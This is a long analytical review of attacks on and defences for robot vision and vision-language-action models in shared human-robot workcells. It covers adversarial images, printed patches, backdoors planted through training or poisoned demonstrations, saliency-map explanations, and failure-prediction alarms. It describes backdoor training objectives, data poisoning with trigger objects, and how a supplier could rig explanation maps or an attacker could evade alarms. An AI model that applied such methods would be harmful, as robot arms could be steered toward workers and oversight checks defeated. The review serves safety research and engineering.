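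| Violation | Task | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cut an apple | 70% | 50% |
| Critical | Open a can | 80% | 30% |
| Critical | Open a box with scissors | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous | Place a cup on a plate | 10% | 20% |
| Dangerous | Put a fork near a plate | 100% | 50% |
| Dangerous | Put an apple on a plate | 70% | 60% |
| Risky | Put a sponge in a sink | 80% | 100% |
| Risky | Pour wine | 30% | 10% |
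| Risky | Take coffee | 50% | 30% |

These rows average 72%, 52% and 50%. If the table is right, the attack worked best on the most serious kind of violation, and the headline figure understates its success on those violations.

The spread in success rates, from 10% to 100% with only 20 test runs per task, matters more than the averages. Both models broke the distance rule in every run with the scissors, but the table gives no violation rate for runs without an attack. The attack may always work in this scenario, or the normal movement may already bring the scissors too close. The 10% for random directions suggests that accidental violations were rare in at least one scenario, but that may not have been the one with the scissors.

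The physical test is the most relevant to worker safety. Huang and colleagues retrained ACT on real recordings to control a UR3 arm that held a knife and was instructed to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them.

Huang and colleagues did not run the attack live in these trials, but altered images they had already recorded and replayed the resulting sequences on the arm. The VLA therefore could not react to what the camera would have shown as the arm went off course. It might have corrected the movement or strayed even further. With only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74% (95% confidence interval). Huang and colleagues don't report how close the knife came.

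Huang and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest that limits on speed and acceleration would catch attacks that cause sudden movements. Sudden movements may also explain part of the difference between the models, since the attack made Baku's movements much more abrupt than ACT's. Huang and colleagues attribute Baku's sensitivity to how it scales its outputs, using only the smallest and largest movements in its training data. ACT uses the average and the standard deviation, which dampens small disturbances.

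### How far do ANNIE's claims hold?

Huang and colleagues call ACT and Baku representative VLAs, which is doubtful. Each has between 10 and 100 million weights, so OpenVLA is at least 70 times as large, and ACT in its original form doesn't take a written instruction. The results show that small networks trained for particular tasks are vulnerable to this attack. Larger models may be vulnerable too, but we can't infer their success rates from this table.

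The attack also requires a lot of access, since the attacker must alter images while the robot is working and, for the main results, know all the model's weights. With a substitute model in place of ACT, success fell from 50% to 10%. Huang and colleagues trained a separate leader for each task, with about 240 demonstrations each, and found that the leaders performed poorly on tasks outside their training.

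They propose that an attacker could reach the images through a camera with a hidden built-in fault, by tampering with the computer's memory, or over the connection to a cloud server that runs the model. They write that attackers can easily change images on their way to the cloud, often over public Wi-Fi. That might be true of a badly designed household robot, but a factory can run a small model like ACT on site, and standard encryption makes it very hard to alter data in transit. An attacker who could still alter traffic in both directions would find it simpler to change the movement commands on their way back. The camera and the memory are more realistic targets for a capable attacker, although attacking them takes much more effort than placing a sticker.

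ANNIE's conditions match ISO/TS 15066 only loosely. The distance condition comes from the safety-rated monitored stop, but ANNIE lets the robot keep moving near a person as long as the gripper stays beyond a fixed distance. This condition ignores the elbow and the rest of the arm, although the specification covers every hazardous moving part.

The speed condition comes from speed and separation monitoring, but its limit is fixed regardless of how far away the person is. An arm can therefore exceed the limit when nobody is within reach, or stay within it when the arm is too close to someone to stop in time.

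The contact condition has the weakest connection to the specification, which protects people. Huang and colleagues assume that nobody is in the robot's immediate area in the risky tasks, so these violations concern damage to equipment. None of ANNIE's three conditions measures the force or pressure that power and force limiting restricts. Counting approaches to a person is still much better than counting failed tasks, but a 50% success rate in ANNIE doesn't mean that half the attacks would breach the specification in a real cell, let alone injure anyone.

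### Patches against OpenVLA

An attacker using a printed patch needs no access to the image stream. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed patches for OpenVLA. Pushing one of the seven numbers OpenVLA outputs into the neighbouring interval hardly changes the movement, so an ordinary attack that only makes the output wrong may achieve little. Their strongest patch pushed the numbers towards whichever end of the range was furthest from the correct value. A second type turned the movement in the wrong direction, and a third forced chosen numbers to zero.

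Without a patch, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the simulated tasks, and a patch of random noise raised that only to 28.3%. With the strongest patch, it failed every task. A patch designed on a version of OpenVLA trained on real recordings was almost as effective against four other versions trained in simulation.

The third type shows that failure rate can be a poor measure of danger. When a patch pushed the movement along just one axis to zero, OpenVLA failed 99.5% of the tasks. By the study's measure, that attack was nearly perfect, but it mainly reduced the arm's movement along that axis, which might have made a person standing nearby safer.

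Wang and colleagues also tested the strongest patch on a UR10e, the same type of arm as in the card-picker experiment. They report that the attack succeeded in over 43% of 100 trials of grasping, placing and handling objects. They give no failure rate for unpatched trials on that arm, so some of these tasks might have failed without the patch. The arm moved erratically during successful attacks, which Wang and colleagues describe as a significant risk to people. The worry is reasonable, but they measured failed tasks and reported no trials with a person in the arm's path. The patch also got past most of the four existing defences they tried.

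The patches have since become more practical. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by a different team (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), criticizes the earlier method for assuming that the attacker has images from the whole task. The team's patch stays in one place and needs only the first 40 frames of tasks that can last 220 to 520 steps. It made four versions of OpenVLA fail between 72% and 90% of simulated tasks, and the team also tested it on real robots. The attacker still needs information from inside the model to design the patch.

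Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, reduced that requirement as well. Some of the 2024 patches had come to look like the joints of a robot arm, although nobody had designed them to. Fu and colleagues think this happened because a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. They made a patch that imitates the arm and suppresses the model's response to the real one, so that it plans from the wrong starting point. When the patch was designed on one model and tried on others, it caused failures in an average of 64% of tasks across 12 models, compared with about 18 to 21% for earlier patches. A plain picture of an arm also worked better than several of the earlier patches.

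A cobot can locate its own arm without a camera, because sensors in its joints measure the joint angles. A VLA that uses those measurements might resist this attack better, but many VLAs don't use them, and those that do can still rely too heavily on the image.

### Triggers planted during training

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model during training. A backdoor is a behaviour that occurs only when a particular trigger is present, such as a red mug on the table. Testing is unlikely to reveal it, because the model works normally without the trigger.

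Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, consider an attacker who controls the training, such as a company that trains models for others. The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker retrains the part of the model that processes images, using this loss:

L = average of ‖f(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − α · average of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here x is an ordinary image, x′ is the same image with the trigger, f gives the features that the retrained part computes, and f_ref gives those of the original model. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images as they were. The second has a minus sign, so lowering the loss pushes the features of images with the trigger as far away as possible. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

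In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part and trains the rest of the model only on ordinary data. The rest never learns to handle the displaced features, so its movements become unpredictable when the trigger appears. The attacker doesn't choose a particular movement. In the simulated runs, the arm started normally and then drifted further and further off course, as the formula for accumulating errors would suggest.

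With a red mug as the trigger, OpenVLA completed at least 95% of tasks in each group when the mug was absent and at most 5% when it was present. The backdoor also survived image compression, added noise and further training. Its survival through further training matters most to a factory, which might download a finished model and adapt it to its own parts. *BadVLA* reports attack success rates between 71% and 100% after retraining on new types of task.

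*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, GoBA, that only requires adding recordings to a public dataset, which is easier than controlling someone's training. The attacker can also choose what the robot does. To make the recordings, people steered a simulated arm to pick up a box with a toxic warning label and put it on the right-hand side of the table, while the written instruction asked for something else. These recordings made up 10% of the training data, or about 56 bad demonstrations alongside 500 good ones.

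The two models trained on this data worked as well as before when the box was absent. When the box was present, π0 moved it to the attacker's chosen place in 97.0% of runs and OpenVLA did so in 58.4%. OpenVLA failed its original task in nearly all of these runs, so here too the failure rate overstates how well the attacker controlled the robot.

*BadVLA* had found that simply adding poisoned data didn't work, and the resulting model failed every task, with or without the trigger. The results probably differ because the poisoned recordings in that test paired the trigger with random movements, while GoBA's showed a complete, sensible action that a model could learn like any other task.

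GoBA's trigger can be very small. A packet of cookies shrunk to 0.1% of its normal volume still worked in 52% of runs. When the trigger was a knife, the robot moved it to the attacker's chosen place in only 26% of runs because the knife is hard to grasp. In another 59%, the robot tried but failed to pick up the knife, or picked it up but didn't put it where the attacker wanted. The study counts those runs as partial successes, although a robot that mishandles a knife could be more dangerous to someone nearby than one that puts it down as intended.

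Other triggers are harder to spot or cause more specific harm. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting position as its trigger, so an inspector would find no suspicious object in the scene. *TMT* (2026), which studies how to detect triggers while a robot is running, describes an attack called DropVLA that makes the gripper open mid-task. If the robot is holding a heavy or hot object near a person, this is the kind of release that ANNIE counts as dangerous.

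In *AttackVLA* (2025), an attacker chooses a long sequence of movements and trains the model to carry it out when a trigger object is in view and the instruction contains a trigger phrase.

### Which tests involve a person?

| Test | Outcome measured | Does the outcome involve a person? |
|---|---|---|
| ANNIE, critical tasks (simulated) | Distance between a tool and a person | Yes, a simulated one |
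| ANNIE, dangerous tasks (simulated) | Speed, or release of an object | Only indirectly |
| ANNIE, risky tasks (simulated) | Contact with forbidden objects | No |
| ANNIE, UR3 with a knife (physical) | Approach to a nearby person | Yes |
| Patches on OpenVLA (simulated and physical) | Failed tasks | No |
| Altered instructions (simulated and physical) | Final position of an object | No |
| *BadVLA* and GoBA (simulated) | Failed tasks, or an object moved to a chosen place | No |

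The evidence that an attack on a VLA can send a real arm towards a person consists of four replayed approaches on one UR3. It is limited for good reason, since researchers should not test an attacked robot holding a knife on a volunteer. But they could use a dummy with force sensors, which would also measure how hard the arm hits.

The same gap affects the search for remedies. Suh and colleagues tried to make VLAs cope with a faulty camera, either by including black images in training or by replacing the faulty image's features inside the model. Both methods helped the robots complete more tasks under some conditions, but they could also increase unintended contact or disturb more surrounding objects. A model that continues without a working camera is useful when nobody is around, but beside a worker it is usually safer for the controller to stop the arm as soon as it detects that the image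 has gone black.

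## What can explanation methods reveal about what the robot saw or missed?

Explanation methods try to find the causes of failures that are not obvious from the camera image, such as a detector missing a worker in a normal image or a VLA turning a knife the wrong way. Most methods for detectors produce saliency maps. A VLA doesn't output a bounding box for such a map to explain, so many researchers study the activity inside the network instead.

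### How D-RISE makes a saliency map

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and checks how well a detection survives. It extends a method for networks that name a whole image, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) had called RISE. D-RISE needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so an engineer can use it on a purchased detector whose weights are secret. It works in five steps:

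1. The engineer picks a box to explain, such as the one around a worker, along with its class.
2. The software makes random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, with every cell randomly set to visible or hidden. The software enlarges the grid to cover the image and shifts it by a random amount.
3. It lays each mask over the image, runs the detector and collects the candidate boxes.
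4. It compares every candidate with the original box. The highest similarity becomes the weight of that mask.
5. It multiplies each mask by its weight and adds them all up. The result is the saliency map.

The similarity in step 4 is a product of three numbers:

similarity = overlap × class similarity × object score

D-RISE calculates the similarity between two boxes by multiplying their overlap, their class similarity and an object score. It measures overlap the same way non-maximum suppression does, and class similarity by comparing the boxes' class probabilities. YOLOv3 gives every candidate box an object score, but D-RISE leaves this score out for detectors that don't compute one. Because of the multiplication, a candidate in the wrong place gets a low similarity even if its class is right.

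Suppose an image has only four regions: a worker's head, torso and legs, and a shelf. Each mask leaves two of them visible. With the head and torso visible, the best candidate has an overlap of 0.90, a class similarity of 0.98 and an object score of 0.91, so the weight is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.91 = 0.80. The six possible masks might give these weights:

| Visible regions | Weight |
|---|---|
| Head and torso | 0.80 |
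| Head and legs | 0.60 |
| Head and shelf | 0.50 |
| Torso and legs | 0.30 |
| Torso and shelf | 0.10 |
| Legs and shelf | 0.10 |

Each region's value is the sum of the weights of the masks that show it. The head gets 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.90, the torso 1.20, the legs 1.00 and the shelf 0.70. This detector relies mostly on the head, so it might miss someone whose head is behind a cabinet door. Only the differences between regions matter, so the shelf's 0.70 doesn't mean that the shelf helped. Most of it comes from the mask that also showed the head.

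Real images need far more masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 per image, which took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN on a powerful graphics card. Their maps showed that detectors often use an object's surroundings, such as the ski poles when detecting skis or the tap when detecting a sink. A detector in a robot cell could likewise use a workbench to detect workers, and miss a worker who steps away from it.

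### A test in a shared cell

In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) tried D-RISE and several alternatives on images of a person working beside a robot arm. The dataset had 96 images from three cameras, with at most one person and one gripper in each. They trained YOLOv8 on 72 images, validated it on 6 and tested it on 18.

Their own method, D-MFPP, changes only the masks. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels at several scales, rather than into a regular grid, and hides patches at random, so mask edges tend to follow object edges. It has to compute new patches for every image.

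They also defined a map-quality score called D-Deletion. The software removes pixels step by step, starting with those the map ranks as most important. After each step, it records the highest score among boxes that have the right class and still overlap the original box enough. D-Deletion is the area under the curve of these scores. Lower is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the detection disappear quickly. If the scores over five steps are 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.24. A poor map might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, an average of 0.68.

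D-Deletion fixes a flaw in an older score, Deletion, which ignores position. Under Deletion, if two workers are in view and the software removes one, the other still counts as a detected person, so even a perfect map gets a bad score.

| Method | D-Deletion, person | D-Deletion, gripper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| RISE | 0.124 | 0.006 | 0.065 |
| D-RISE | 0.082 | 0.006 | 0.044 |

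LIME, an older method, hides patches of similar pixels and fits a simple linear model to the effects. D-RISE outperforms LIME and RISE only on average, although Andres and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. For the person, LIME did better than D-RISE on every measure they used. For example, the highest point of LIME's map was always inside the person's box, compared with 87.5% of the time for D-RISE. D-RISE has the better average because of its results for the gripper, which matters less for safety.

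The argument for D-MFPP is that it needs fewer masks than D-RISE. With 500 masks, D-MFPP scored 0.051 and D-RISE 0.070, where lower is better. But D-RISE did better with 1,000 masks, scoring 0.052 against 0.068, and slightly better with 5,000 and 10,000. D-MFPP's score got worse when the number of masks doubled, which suggests that chance has a large effect with only 18 test images. D-RISE's score also varied with the size of the YOLOv8 detector without a consistent trend, from 0.229 for the small version to 0.044 for the medium and 0.157 for the large. Differences of a few thousandths between methods therefore mean little.

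A simpler method, which slides a small window across the image and hides whatever is under it, gave no explanation for detections of people. Hiding a small part of a large object probably changes the detection too little.

D-RISE had a much clearer advantage on a second dataset, which shows the assembly of battery kits. Its images contain several identical batteries, and for single batteries D-RISE scored 0.031 against 0.436 for RISE, which produces one map for the whole class. Two workers standing close together would pose the same problem. However, the battery dataset has only seven images, and no image of the shared cell contains two people, so the study doesn't show whether the advantage carries over to workers.

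The maps of the shared cell may not reveal what makes the detector mislabel a person. YOLOv8's standard software returns only the most likely class for each box, so Andres and colleagues dropped class similarity from the formula for weighting masks. A mask that made the detector relabel the person as something else would therefore still get a high weight, as long as the box stayed in place. An engineer would want to find this error in a system that slows down for people but ignores carts.

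Second, the faces in the dataset were blurred for privacy, and both RISE and D-RISE highlighted the person's head. The detector may have learned to recognise heads or a blurred patch that no worker in a real cell would have. A saliency map shows which pixels matter but not what the network recognises in them, so it would look the same in either case.

### When there is no box to explain

D-RISE starts from a bounding box, and the detector doesn't produce one for a person it misses. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the box need not come from the detector, so someone can draw one around the missed person. The saliency map then shows which image regions made nearby candidate detections more or less similar to the drawn box.

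But someone first has to know that the detector missed a person. When it misses someone while the robot is running, the explanation software has no box to work from and produces no map for that person. An engineer who reviews maps of a day's detections therefore sees only the workers the detector found. To find the others, a plant needs a second source, such as a laser scanner that registered something where the detector reported nobody, or a person who labels recorded video.

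The confidence threshold can also prevent D-RISE from explaining a miss. Andres and colleagues counted a detection as valid only if it scored at least 0.7. If the software deletes weaker candidates before D-RISE receives them, and a worker's score never reaches 0.7 under any mask, every mask gets a weight of zero and the map is blank. Studying misses therefore requires keeping the candidates that score below the threshold.

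Even when the detector produces a suitable candidate box, the map may not explain why it missed the object. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, takes the candidate box closest to the missed object and maps the regions that affected its class. For one missed motorcycle, the map clearly highlighted the tank, the right throttle and other surfaces. The detector had used the right parts, but its score for "motorcycle" was only 0.13, against a threshold of 0.5, and the map doesn't show why those parts weren't enough.

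It may be more useful to ask which component of the detector caused it to miss an object. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) defined five mechanisms behind missed objects, each a failure of one component. In Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, they found that the mix of mechanisms differed considerably between standard test images and images from robots. An engineer who fixes the most common mechanism on a public dataset might therefore be working on the wrong part of a robot's detector.

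An alarm can sometimes flag an object even when the detector drew no box around it. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) found that when a detector missed a traffic sign, its internal feature maps were usually still active at the sign's position. A second classifier checked these active regions for missed signs. The same method could work for missed workers, but the second classifier can also make mistakes, and it can't find a worker who produced no activity in the maps.

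### Are the maps faithful, and can someone fake them?

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computed. A map can look plausible without being faithful. Some widely used methods produce nearly the same map, which mostly traces the edges in the image, even after all the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran this check on D-RISE, its maps became unintelligible. They also used artificial markers to plant false cues in a detector's training data, to test how well the maps would reveal them.

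Passing the random-weights check shows only that the map depends on the trained network. Masking creates another problem. A worker with black patches over half the body is an out-of-distribution input, so the detection may disappear because the image is unusual rather than because the hidden region was important. D-Deletion can't reveal this problem because it also removes pixels. If the head appears important on the map, a useful physical check is to hold a board in front of a dummy's head and see whether the detection disappears.

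Even if an explanation method produces faithful maps for an honestly trained model, someone who controls the model could manipulate them. The masks used by D-RISE could serve as a backdoor trigger, and they are far more conspicuous than the red mug in *BadVLA*. In principle, a dishonest supplier could train a detector to produce reassuring maps when it detects masked images and to behave differently on ordinary ones. The maps would then not show how the detector behaves in the robot cell.

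An attacker who can change only the image may be able to mislead gradient-based maps. An attacker who also has the model's weights could search for the kind of instability that Bhusal and colleagues found, in which the map changes but the output hardly does. The shared-cell study did not test the maps against an attacker.

Maps can also help investigators trace an attack. If the targeted patch in the card-picker experiment made the detector report a card at the hand, a D-RISE map of that false box would probably highlight the patch. An investigator could then cover the patch in the stored image and run the detector again to see whether the false box disappears.

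### A concept layer for handing over tools

Some researchers build the explanation into the model and let the robot act on it. Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria* for a cobot that picks up tools and hands them to a worker. Two depth cameras film the workbench, and YOLOv5 finds the eight kinds of tools. A second network then predicts where and at what angle a UR5e arm should grip each one.

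Farhad and colleagues gave the grasping network an extra layer that picks out features and correlates them with the class of tool. Engineers can treat these features as concepts. Depending on whether a certain concept is present, the system rejects some grips and rotates others so that the worker receives the tool in a safer position.

The arm picked up the tool in 57 of 70 attempts (81.4%). This figure excludes attempts that failed because the detector made a mistake, so the complete system did worse. It also measures whether the gripper lifted the tool, whereas the safety criterion concerns which end of a knife points at the worker. To test the safety criterion, the researchers would have to count safe and unsafe handovers with the concept layer on and off.

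There is also some reason to doubt the concepts. The layer responded similarly to the file, the knife and the screwdriver, which Farhad and colleagues attribute to their similar shapes. Safe handover requires distinguishing a blade from a handle, and a feature that merely correlates with long, thin tools can't do that reliably. The detector also confused some of these tools. Farhad and colleagues say this did not affect grasping, because the arm tries to grip the object whatever its label, but it could still affect safety if the robot handled a knife like a file.

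### Do saliency maps help people?

Even a faithful saliency map is of little use to an engineer who draws the wrong conclusion from it. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies that measured how well people performed a task with saliency maps, leaving aside how much they liked or trusted the maps. Of the 47 studies that compared people who had maps with people who didn't, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could report different results for different conditions.

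The task made the biggest difference to how much maps helped. They were most consistently helpful for finding bugs, such as a model's reliance on an accidental quirk of its training data. This is encouraging for engineers who want to know whether a detector depends on a workbench or a blurred face. But in one study, people with maps could not always tell whether a model relied on a picture's content or its caption. Professional developers also told interviewers that they sometimes stopped looking after finding the first apparent problem in only a few examples.

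Maps did not help people understand why a model confused two similar classes, probably because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same. In one study, they helped people recognise a model that had learned a false cue, but not one that failed on out-of-distribution images. This is discouraging because unfamiliar clothing and postures are among the most likely reasons a robot would miss a worker.

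Maps can also make people trust a model too much. Several studies found that people shown maps agreed with the model more often even when it was wrong, and in one of them medical experts diagnosed disease in healthy patients. The evidence on attacks is mixed. In one study, maps helped people predict the errors of an attacked model, but in another they made people worse at classifying the altered images themselves.

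Müller also found that automatic quality scores usually disagreed with user studies. D-Deletion is an automatic score, so a good result doesn't mean the map will help an engineer find more faults.

The review is limited as evidence about robot cells. Most of the studies used everyday photographs and untrained participants, only four involved AI experts, and about half reported no statistical analysis. A direct test would be to give safety engineers recorded images from a cell and ask them to predict, with and without maps, which workers the detector will miss.

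### Looking inside a VLA

Each layer of a VLA represents the current situation as thousands of numbers, called activations. Superposition makes them hard to read one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites the activations as a sum of simpler parts:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is that feature's current strength. Training forces most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers then look at what the robot is doing whenever a feature is strong, for example carrying a can, and name the feature accordingly, though the name is still only a guess.

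Researchers can test whether a feature's name is right by steering. They change the model's activations while it runs and check whether the robot's behaviour changes as the name predicts. If raising a "slow" feature slows the arm, the model probably uses that feature to set the arm's speed.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered two VLAs using individual neurons rather than a sparse autoencoder, because training an autoencoder takes more data than robot researchers usually have. VLAs are built from models that produce text, so the researchers could work out which words each neuron makes more likely. They picked groups of neurons linked to words such as "slow", "fast" or "up" and fixed their activity at a chosen level.

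In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% further on average with increased activation in the "fast" neurons than in the "slow" ones. Häon and colleagues steered another model, π0-FAST, on a real UR5 arm as it moved soft toys, with ten runs for each setting. Increasing activation in the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, but doing the same with the "high" neurons made little difference.

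In the speed test on the real arm, the researchers computed what the model would have done with the "slow" neurons raised, and its proposed movements were smaller. But the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, so steering never slowed a real robot in that test. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of neurons can mix up "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". An ordinary speed limit in the controller protects someone nearby much better, because it holds whatever the model computes.

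In a more drastic intervention, Grant, Zhao and Wang (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, 2026) recorded a VLA's activations during one task and inserted them while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. In simulation, the VLA π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 runs.

They repeated this on a real UR10e arm. When they inserted activations from a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, even though the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse swap worked in 18 of 26 trials. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on air or on whatever block was there.

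Grant and colleagues say this explains why VLAs often fail when an object moves by a few centimetres. It may be part of the reason, but the inserted activations came from the old scene, so it isn't surprising that they contained the old position. Without the intervention, the same model went to the object's new position. The experiment does show that these activations hold coordinates in the workspace rather than a general idea such as "pick up the toy". An arm driven by them would close its gripper at the old position even if a hand were there.

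The study also shows a risk in relying on sparse autoencoders. One version reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations, but when the researchers ran the model on the reproduced activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The missing part evidently included essential information about the differences between successive stages of the movement. A version that kept those stages separate preserved most of the performance. Switching off a single feature often had no effect, which suggests that the models store the same concept in several places.

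A model can also hold information that it doesn't use. Grant and colleagues used π0.5's activations to identify which type of instruction the model had received, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, the model did it anyway in 97% of 30 runs. An inspector who found "do not" represented inside the model might wrongly conclude that the robot would obey.

### Predicting failure from internal activity

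Researchers have tried to use the same activations to warn that a robot is about to fail. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 simulated runs of OpenVLA on ten household tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features and trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the average activity over 40 steps, whether a run would fail. They held out 95 runs for testing.

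Accuracy here means the chance that a failed run gets a higher predicted risk than a successful one, where 0.5 means guessing. Over all test runs, it was 0.81 with the autoencoder and 0.80 with the raw activations. The autoencoder made the prediction easier to interpret but hardly more accurate.

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough. Rogers and colleagues restored the simulator to earlier moments in each failed run and let the robot continue several times, to find the point after which it almost never succeeded. Before that point, the accuracy was 0.71. The results depended heavily on the alarm threshold:

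| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its runs and its alarm uses the middle threshold. In 1,000 runs, about 28 of the 50 failures trigger an alarm in time, but about 238 of the 950 successful runs also trigger one. Only about one in ten of these alarms is justified, and workers would soon learn to ignore them.

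The accuracy may also depend partly on recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs when putting away a book and in 12% when putting two moka pots on a stove. A predictor that only recognised the moka pots would do fairly well without detecting that anything was going wrong. Rogers and colleagues compared their predictor with one that always predicts the most common outcome at each step, which doesn't rule this out. One of their features is more convincing, because 29 of the 30 runs in which it was strongest failed, and those runs came from four tasks. It was strong when the robot had almost stopped moving near its target.

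Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, estimated the share of the task that remains from a simple weighted sum of π0.5's activations. They raised an alarm when progress fell too far behind the usual schedule. The alarm worked well on simulated runs with blurred, noisy, discoloured or partly covered images, although it had never been trained on such images. But the estimate hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, so it mostly tracked how far along the task looked from the scene. Changing the progress signal inside the model didn't change the robot's behaviour.

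Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt so far in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained a small network, VLA-TuG, on the activations of π0.5 and GR00T, using 228 simulated tasks and 8 real ones. People had marked the moment in each failed run when the robot made an obvious mistake or got stuck. Training on the steps before that moment improved early detection, probably because later activations reflect a run that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail.

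Earlier alarms usually limited only false alarms. VLA-TuG also limits missed failures, which matter more for safety. The user chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate α, the lowest acceptable share β of failures caught in time, and a small probability δ that the guarantee is wrong. The method then looks for an alarm threshold that meets both targets with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In tests on familiar tasks, both targets were met whenever the method found such a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the older methods. A factory that gives its robot a new part to handle therefore can't assume the guarantee still applies.

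VLA-TuG takes less than a thousandth of a second per step and also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grip. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines an alarm that reacts to erratic movement with one that can warn before it starts. Its developers tested it on six real tasks, including stacking and opening a drawer.

None of this work on VLAs appears to have included an attacker or a person in the robot's workspace. The alarms predict failed tasks, so they weren't designed to catch cases like the one in which Suh and colleagues' arm completed its task but touched something it shouldn't have. Bhardwaj and colleagues disturbed their test images to imitate poor light and a shaking camera, and such changes are much easier to detect than ones designed to escape notice. An attacker who knows the weights of both the model and the alarm could try to mislead both at once, just as stronger attacks got past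 the rules for rejecting altered images.

### Four uses, with different requirements

The evidence best supports using explanation methods to debug a detector before deployment. An engineer then has time to wait 70 seconds for each map and can check every suspicion by changing the scene and running the detector again. Images of workers the detector missed are the most valuable to study. A setup like Bajrami and colleagues', in which the camera only records, would be a good way to collect them.

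Saliency maps are unsuitable for warnings during operation because they are too slow and need a bounding box to start from. Alarms based on the model's internal activity are fast enough. They could reduce the number of damaged parts and stalled robots, and a false alarm does little harm if the robot only pauses briefly. But an alarm that misses even a tenth of failures can't replace the equipment that protects people, and nobody has yet trained one to predict contact with a person.

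After an accident, investigators know where the person was and can draw the bounding box that the detector missed. They can run D-RISE later if the plant has kept the original image, the exact version of the model and its settings. Heavily compressed video may not be good enough, because compression can erase the faint pattern that an attack added. For a VLA, the plant would also have to keep the instruction, the preceding images and any random numbers the model used, or the model may not repeat the movement. A saliency map can suggest a cause, such as a patch on a box, but investigators should confirm it by removing the patch from the image and checking whether the detector then finds the person.

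Explanations are weakest as evidence for certification. A map describes one image, and no number of sensible-looking maps can be converted into a PFH_D. A manufacturer could reasonably use maps to document how it found a fault and confirmed the repair. VLA-TuG's guarantees do concern rates, but the rates are shares of runs estimated from a few thousand recordings of failed and successful tasks, far too few to demonstrate PL d.

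## Which defences make learned perception harder to mislead, and what do they cost?

Explanation methods can help an engineer discover that a patch on a box made the detector miss a worker, but removing that box doesn't protect against other patches. A defence can change the network, look for signs of an attack, hide parts of the image, or check the result against other information. All of these have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy when there is no attack, slower processing or unnecessary robot stops. The loss of accuracy is especially serious because a detector that resists attacks but misses more workers in normal operation may leave them less safe overall.

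### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

In the notation used earlier for attacks, adversarial training tries to solve this problem:

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i max_(x̃_i) L(θ, x̃_i, y_i), where no pixel of x̃_i differs from x_i by more than ε

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the altered version x̃_i with the highest loss for each of the n training images x_i. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average of those losses. The software alternates between the two because every change to the weights calls for new attacks. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training normally approximates it with the fast gradient sign method or a few gradient steps. The network learns to resist attacks of that kind and size, with no guarantee against stronger ones.

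Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tried adversarial training on a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. The person uses gestures to make the robot start or stop following, and a neural network classifies the camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle". An attack that changed each pixel by only 2 of 255 brightness steps could turn a stop command into a start command. The researchers trained the network against attacks of different sizes, then tested each version on the real robot in seven scenarios without attacks.

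| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on ordinary validation images | Misread gestures on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (ordinary training) | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
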